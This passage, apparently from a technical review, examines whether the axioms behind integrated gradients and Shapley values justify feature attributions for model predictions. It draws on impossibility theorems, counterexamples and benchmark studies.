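Generalized Integrated Gradients uses measure theory to extend the straight-line integral to functions that combine smooth changes with jumps, including compositions like this one. Merrill and colleagues say it has no free parameters and is the only method that satisfies a small set of reasonable axioms for such models. They count the lack of free parameters as an advantage over Shapley values, which require a choice of what the model outputs when some features are absent. But filling in absent features from a fixed baseline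 removes that choice, and the straight-line method also needs a baseline.

Their argument for uniqueness has weaknesses even for smooth models. They cite the 2017 symmetry theorem to select the straight line, but the serial path is a counterexample to that theorem. Their own symmetry axiom is also too strong, because it requires equal shares for any two variables that are interchangeable in the function, even if their values differ. For x₁ + x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 2), linearity, dummy and completeness require shares of (1, 2), while this axiom requires (1.5, 1.5), so no method can satisfy all four conditions. Limiting the axiom to variables with equal baselines and equal inputs removes the contradiction, but the axiom then no longer applies to the tree at (1, 0.8), and giving the second input all the credit there needs a separate justification.

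## Whether fairness axioms justify explanations of model predictions

Cornell used Aumann-Shapley shares to set telephone charges, and the axioms described what the people paying those charges could fairly ask for. An attribution of a model's prediction is not a charge that anyone has to pay. If a bank tells an applicant that income contributed 0.3 to a credit score, the applicant needs that statement to be true and useful.

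The language of payment carried over from cost sharing to model explanations. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* notes that Sundararajan and colleagues defended implementation invariance by describing attribution as assigning blame or credit for an output. The paper's own standard for explaining classifiers is closer to truth than to fairness, because it requires something in the model to justify the mention of each feature in an explanation.

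### Seven axioms and their reasons

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain several of the axioms without mentioning payment. Linearity means that if a model averages several submodels, its attributions are the average of theirs. Completeness makes each attribution a part of the change in the model's output from the baseline, which gives its size and sign a meaning. The table compares such reasons with the economic ones.

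| Axiom | Reason in cost sharing | Reason for models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | One invoice or two, users owe the same | A sum of models has the sum of their explanations | For ensembles, yes; otherwise it is mostly convenient |
| Dummy | Nobody pays for a cost they cannot affect | A feature the model never uses gets zero | Yes, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature |
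| Completeness | Someone has to pay the whole bill | Shares are on the scale of the output | Weakly, since no bill needs paying |
| Positivity | Nobody earns money by adding to the cost | A feature that can only raise the output is not reported as lowering it | Yes, for changes from the baseline |
| Scale invariance | Kilograms or tons, the charge is the same | Converting units does not change the model | Yes, but only for linear changes of scale |
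| Symmetry | Equals pay equally | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit | Yes for the formula, less clearly if one feature causes the other |
| Proportionality | The same good has the same price | Parts of a weighted sum get proportional credit | Only for models built on such a sum |

Of the axioms, completeness loses the most justification in the move from cost sharing to model explanations. A telephone company that collects 36 on a bill of 72 has a shortfall, but attributions that add up to half the change in a score cause no such problem. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* gives the usual practical reason for the axiom, which is that it keeps attributions on roughly the same scale as the model's output. That makes them easier to read, but the axiom constrains only their sum.

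Cost sharing also has an obvious baseline, zero demand, while models rarely have an equivalent. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which black images, noise, blurred images and averages led to different attributions, and finds no generally accepted rule for choosing a baseline. The paper proposes using one on the decision boundary, where the model gives competing classes equal scores. Integrated gradients satisfies all seven axioms with any of these baselines, so the axioms don't determine which one to use.

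### The case for axioms

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the definition of an attribution method alone allows many rules that do not track importance at all. Axioms exclude these rules, including the earlier one that gave every change the wrong sign.

Axioms also make mistakes visible. If the shares do not add up to the change in output, the software has probably used too few steps for the integral. The share of −1.5 that Sundararajan and Najmi reported for a minimum violates positivity. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom also holds for every model the proof covers, while a good benchmark score may not transfer to another data set.

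Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method depends on different assumptions. Axioms make those assumptions explicit so that people can debate them.

These are good reasons to prefer a method with known properties, but they don't show that a particular reader can use its numbers to answer their question. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call such axioms meaningful sanity checks that don't determine what a correct explanation would be.

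In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) propose judging explanations by the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change they are meant to explain. This comes close to treating the check as the goal. For smooth models the gap is zero for every path method, including the earlier path that looped around the unit square and produced a negative share. Measuring it can therefore catch numerical errors, but doesn't help in choosing between paths.

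### Additivity and interacting features

Game theorists doubted the additivity axiom long before it was used to explain neural networks. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. The sum of two games often has no natural interpretation, although it does for telephone bills, because a supplier can send two invoices.

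Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values make sense for additive models, where each feature gets its coefficient times its distance from the average, but they object to how Shapley values handle interactions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the product, whatever its value. For x₁x₂ at (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same attributions. But raising x₂ by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising x₁ by 0.1 increases it by 1%.

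Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, likewise see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. But dropping the additivity axiom does not necessarily lead to a different method. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) applies Young's characterization of the Shapley value to classifiers. This characterization replaces additivity with the condition that a feature's value depends only on its marginal contributions. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value for interacting features must therefore also reject this condition or another of Young's axioms.

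Duplicate features cause a separate problem. Suppose both features in the product equal 1, and we credit each one according to how much knowing its value changes the average output. Each gets 1/2. Adding a third column that copies x₂ turns this into the patent game, with x₁ as the patent holder, and changes the shares to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Kumar and colleagues note that two audits of effectively the same model could reach different conclusions about a sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditor counts its copy.

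Integrated gradients has a similar problem. If the features are always 0 or 1 and x₃ copies x₂, the following models agree on all possible data, but their attributions at (1, 1, 1) differ.

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁(x₂ + x₃)/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Implementation invariance does not help, because the models are different functions. They return 1, 1/2 and 0 at (1, 1, 0), an input that never occurs in the data.

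Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley values with how people explain things to each other. In an example they take from the literature on explanation, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. This is the same as the patent game, so the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. That seems a reasonable way to divide money, but as an answer to "why are its wings long?" it includes both mutations, which most people would leave out.

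### Choosing features and finding irrelevant ones

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses toy games to argue that the axioms can work against choosing a small set of useful features. In a simple case, features 2 and 3 are copies that improve a model's accuracy by 8 points, either alone or together, and feature 1 always adds another 2 points. Symmetry makes the copies share their 8 points equally, so the Shapley values are (2, 4, 4). An analyst who keeps the two highest-ranked features therefore keeps both copies and gains 8 points, although feature 1 with either copy would gain 10.

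The credit was divided correctly between the features, but that division is not a sound basis for choosing which features to keep. Two workers who can do the same job might well split the pay for it, but an employer who needs only one of them should not use their shares to decide whom to hire.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They show that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant features can have Shapley values of zero, even for the same prediction.

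Suppose a lender rejects only applicants who have debts and no collateral. For an applicant with both debts and collateral, the collateral alone guarantees approval, so the debts are irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the average approval rate is 3/4, and the Shapley values are 3/8 for collateral and −1/8 for debts. The −1/8 comes entirely from the case where the lender doesn't know about the collateral. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes misleading Shapley values to cases like this and argues that some coalitions should not count.

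*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues against the possible defense that relevance and attribution are different measures, because this is not how people have justified Shapley values. An influential 2010 paper stated that any feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. The dummy axiom guarantees zero only for a feature that never affects the model, and debts do affect this lender's decisions about other applicants. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* changes the definition of the game to remove some of these failures while keeping the Shapley formula.

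### A positive share and a falling output

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They ask whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model behaves near the input. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

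The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here requires only that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share depends on its own function alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, as does SHAP, a popular group of Shapley-value methods, when it replaces absent features with values from a data set.

For a model with one feature, completeness alone determines the feature's share, which is the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The models below have a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

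| Model | Share | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 |
| 5 − 9x up to x = ½, then x | −4 | 1 |

The first three models have the same share, yet a small increase in x raises the output of one, barely changes that of another and lowers that of the third. The last model is identical to the first near the input but has a share of −4. The Aumann-Shapley, serial and Shapley-Shubik methods all give these shares. Even if a theorem proves that one of them is the only method satisfying certain axioms, its shares still don't determine the slope.

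Bilodeau and colleagues state the idea in terms of tests. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the model is rising or falling near the input. A coin flip is right half the time in either case. Always answering "rising" is right every time for rising models and never for falling ones. For each strategy, the success rates for rising and falling models add up to 1. By the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

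The proof takes any two local behaviors, one for each answer, and extends each to a full model. The models' slopes can be chosen freely away from the input, so both models can have the same attribution. If the test outputs "rising" with probability q given that attribution, it is right with probability q for one model and 1 − q for the other. The guaranteed rates therefore cannot add up to more than 1.

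The theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method that satisfies its two axioms, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

The plain gradient can pass this test if the changes are small enough, although Sundararajan and colleagues rejected it for violating their sensitivity axiom. In their example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, which is the correct effect of a slight change in x. The integrated gradients share is 1, which is the correct amount that x added compared with the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who proved several of the uniqueness theorems, do not expect any single method to be the best.

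### How rich the models have to be

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighborhood that interests the user, as a black image or a training set normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behavior of interest with linear pieces elsewhere, as moderately sized ReLU networks can. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the result still holds when the models' steepness is limited.

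Linear models are not rich enough, and complete and linear methods describe them correctly. A weaker restriction on the model can also help. A user may know that raising a feature always moves the output in the same direction, but not which direction. If the path is monotone and the feature's share is non-zero, the sign of the share divided by the feature's change from baseline gives the direction. The theory of path methods has a practical use here, but it depends on knowledge about the model that the attribution does not supply.

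The theorem is also only about guarantees, so a test could still do well on most models and fail on a few strange ones. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with the simple family axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They find that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope more than a quarter of the time. Their proof uses a baseline distribution with mean zero, a condition missing from the statement. Without it, the rate can be much lower, such as about 1% for n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9.

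Their experiments used ten networks trained on each of eight data sets, five of them tables (on credit approval and the origin of wines, for example) and three of them image collections. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% across the data sets. For 20 test examples, they moved individual features by up to 10% of their range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked, at 40 thresholds, whether they could predict from the attributions which direction raised the output and which features had a large effect.

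SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Three local methods, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The test for direction has a weakness, though, because it counts a larger attribution as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. For the model f(x) = x with a baseline of zero, an input of −1 has an attribution of −1, although raising x still raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues centered the tabular features at zero, so this reversal affects every value below the average and would make the test wrong even for a linear model. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids the reversal, and did generally perform better. The reversal cannot explain the poor results of integrated gradients on images, where pixel values start at zero.

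Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task and then querying the model directly. To test whether a feature matters, one can change it at random many times and check whether the output changes. If the slope never exceeds 1 and the output changes by at least 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05, then it must differ from its original value on at least a fifth of that range. In that case, 11 random trials will detect the change more than 90% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. They estimate roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten pixels of a watermark.

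### Tests against a known answer

Haufe and colleagues raise a problem that querying the model cannot solve, which is that a good model can use a feature unrelated to the target. If a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the blood-pressure reading. In their simplest example, the target Y is independent of x₂, the other feature is x₁ = Y − x₂, and the model recovers Y exactly as x₁ + x₂.

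If Y = 1 and x₂ = 3, then x₁ = −2, and the shares from a zero baseline are (−2, 3). The second feature gets the larger share although it carries no information about Y by itself. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should report a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Linearity, dummy and completeness force the share of 3, so no method can satisfy both these axioms and their criterion. The share correctly describes the model's formula, but it misleads a doctor who takes it as evidence that age is linked to the disease.

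They want researchers to state the problem, then test methods on data with known answers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that nobody knows the right answer in advance for real images, because a model may recognize a bird by the trees behind it. The paper instead places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds, so that the shape should be the only clue to the class.

Benchmarks with numerical answers are harder to design because someone has to decide how much credit each feature deserves. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features, 15 of which are noise. When the underlying scores are linear, its correct answer is based on each weight times the feature's distance from the mean. Every method that satisfies linearity, dummy and completeness would give those products for the linear scores themselves, so the standard favors no particular path. But the methods have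 to explain a trained ReLU network, whose outputs need not be linear, so those that use different paths can still get different grades. For one of its nonlinear data sets, the correct answer is based on each input times the slope of the true score. This rule violates completeness, so a method can lose points there for satisfying that axiom.

*CAS* (2026) simulates three treatments, computes the outcome for all eight combinations, and uses the exact Shapley division as the truth. This tests how well a method estimates Shapley values from data, but assumes they are the right target. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a more independent standard in its simulation, the true effects of intervening on features. It compares these effects with the rankings from integrated gradients and from a causal variant, in systems of 100 to 1,000 features. The main version of the test gives the causal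 variant the true mechanisms that generated the data, so any advantage over the ordinary method partly reflects this extra information.

Researchers can also measure effects inside a network by replacing a component's activity and recording how the output changes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that a common gradient-based estimate of these effects can be negatively correlated with the measured effects once training has converged, and it uses integrated gradients as the remedy. In this setting, researchers can check the accuracy of integrated gradients against the measured effects, regardless of which axioms the method satisfies.

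We may learn little about the data even from a correct description of one network. *Signal or noise?* trained networks on the same heart recordings from different random starting points. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper relates this to implementation invariance, but that axiom covers only networks that compute the same function, and two accurate networks can compute different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for strongly correlated features. If equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and rank every pair of features.

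Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to the difficulties with axioms by keeping only linearity. They choose attributions for simple models that output 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and build all other models as sums of these. In their two-feature example, the share of x₁ is the model's average output when x₁ has its actual value and x₂ varies from 0 to 1. For a model that returns x₂, this gives x₁ a share of 1/2 although the model never uses x₁, a result the dummy axiom would have ruled out.
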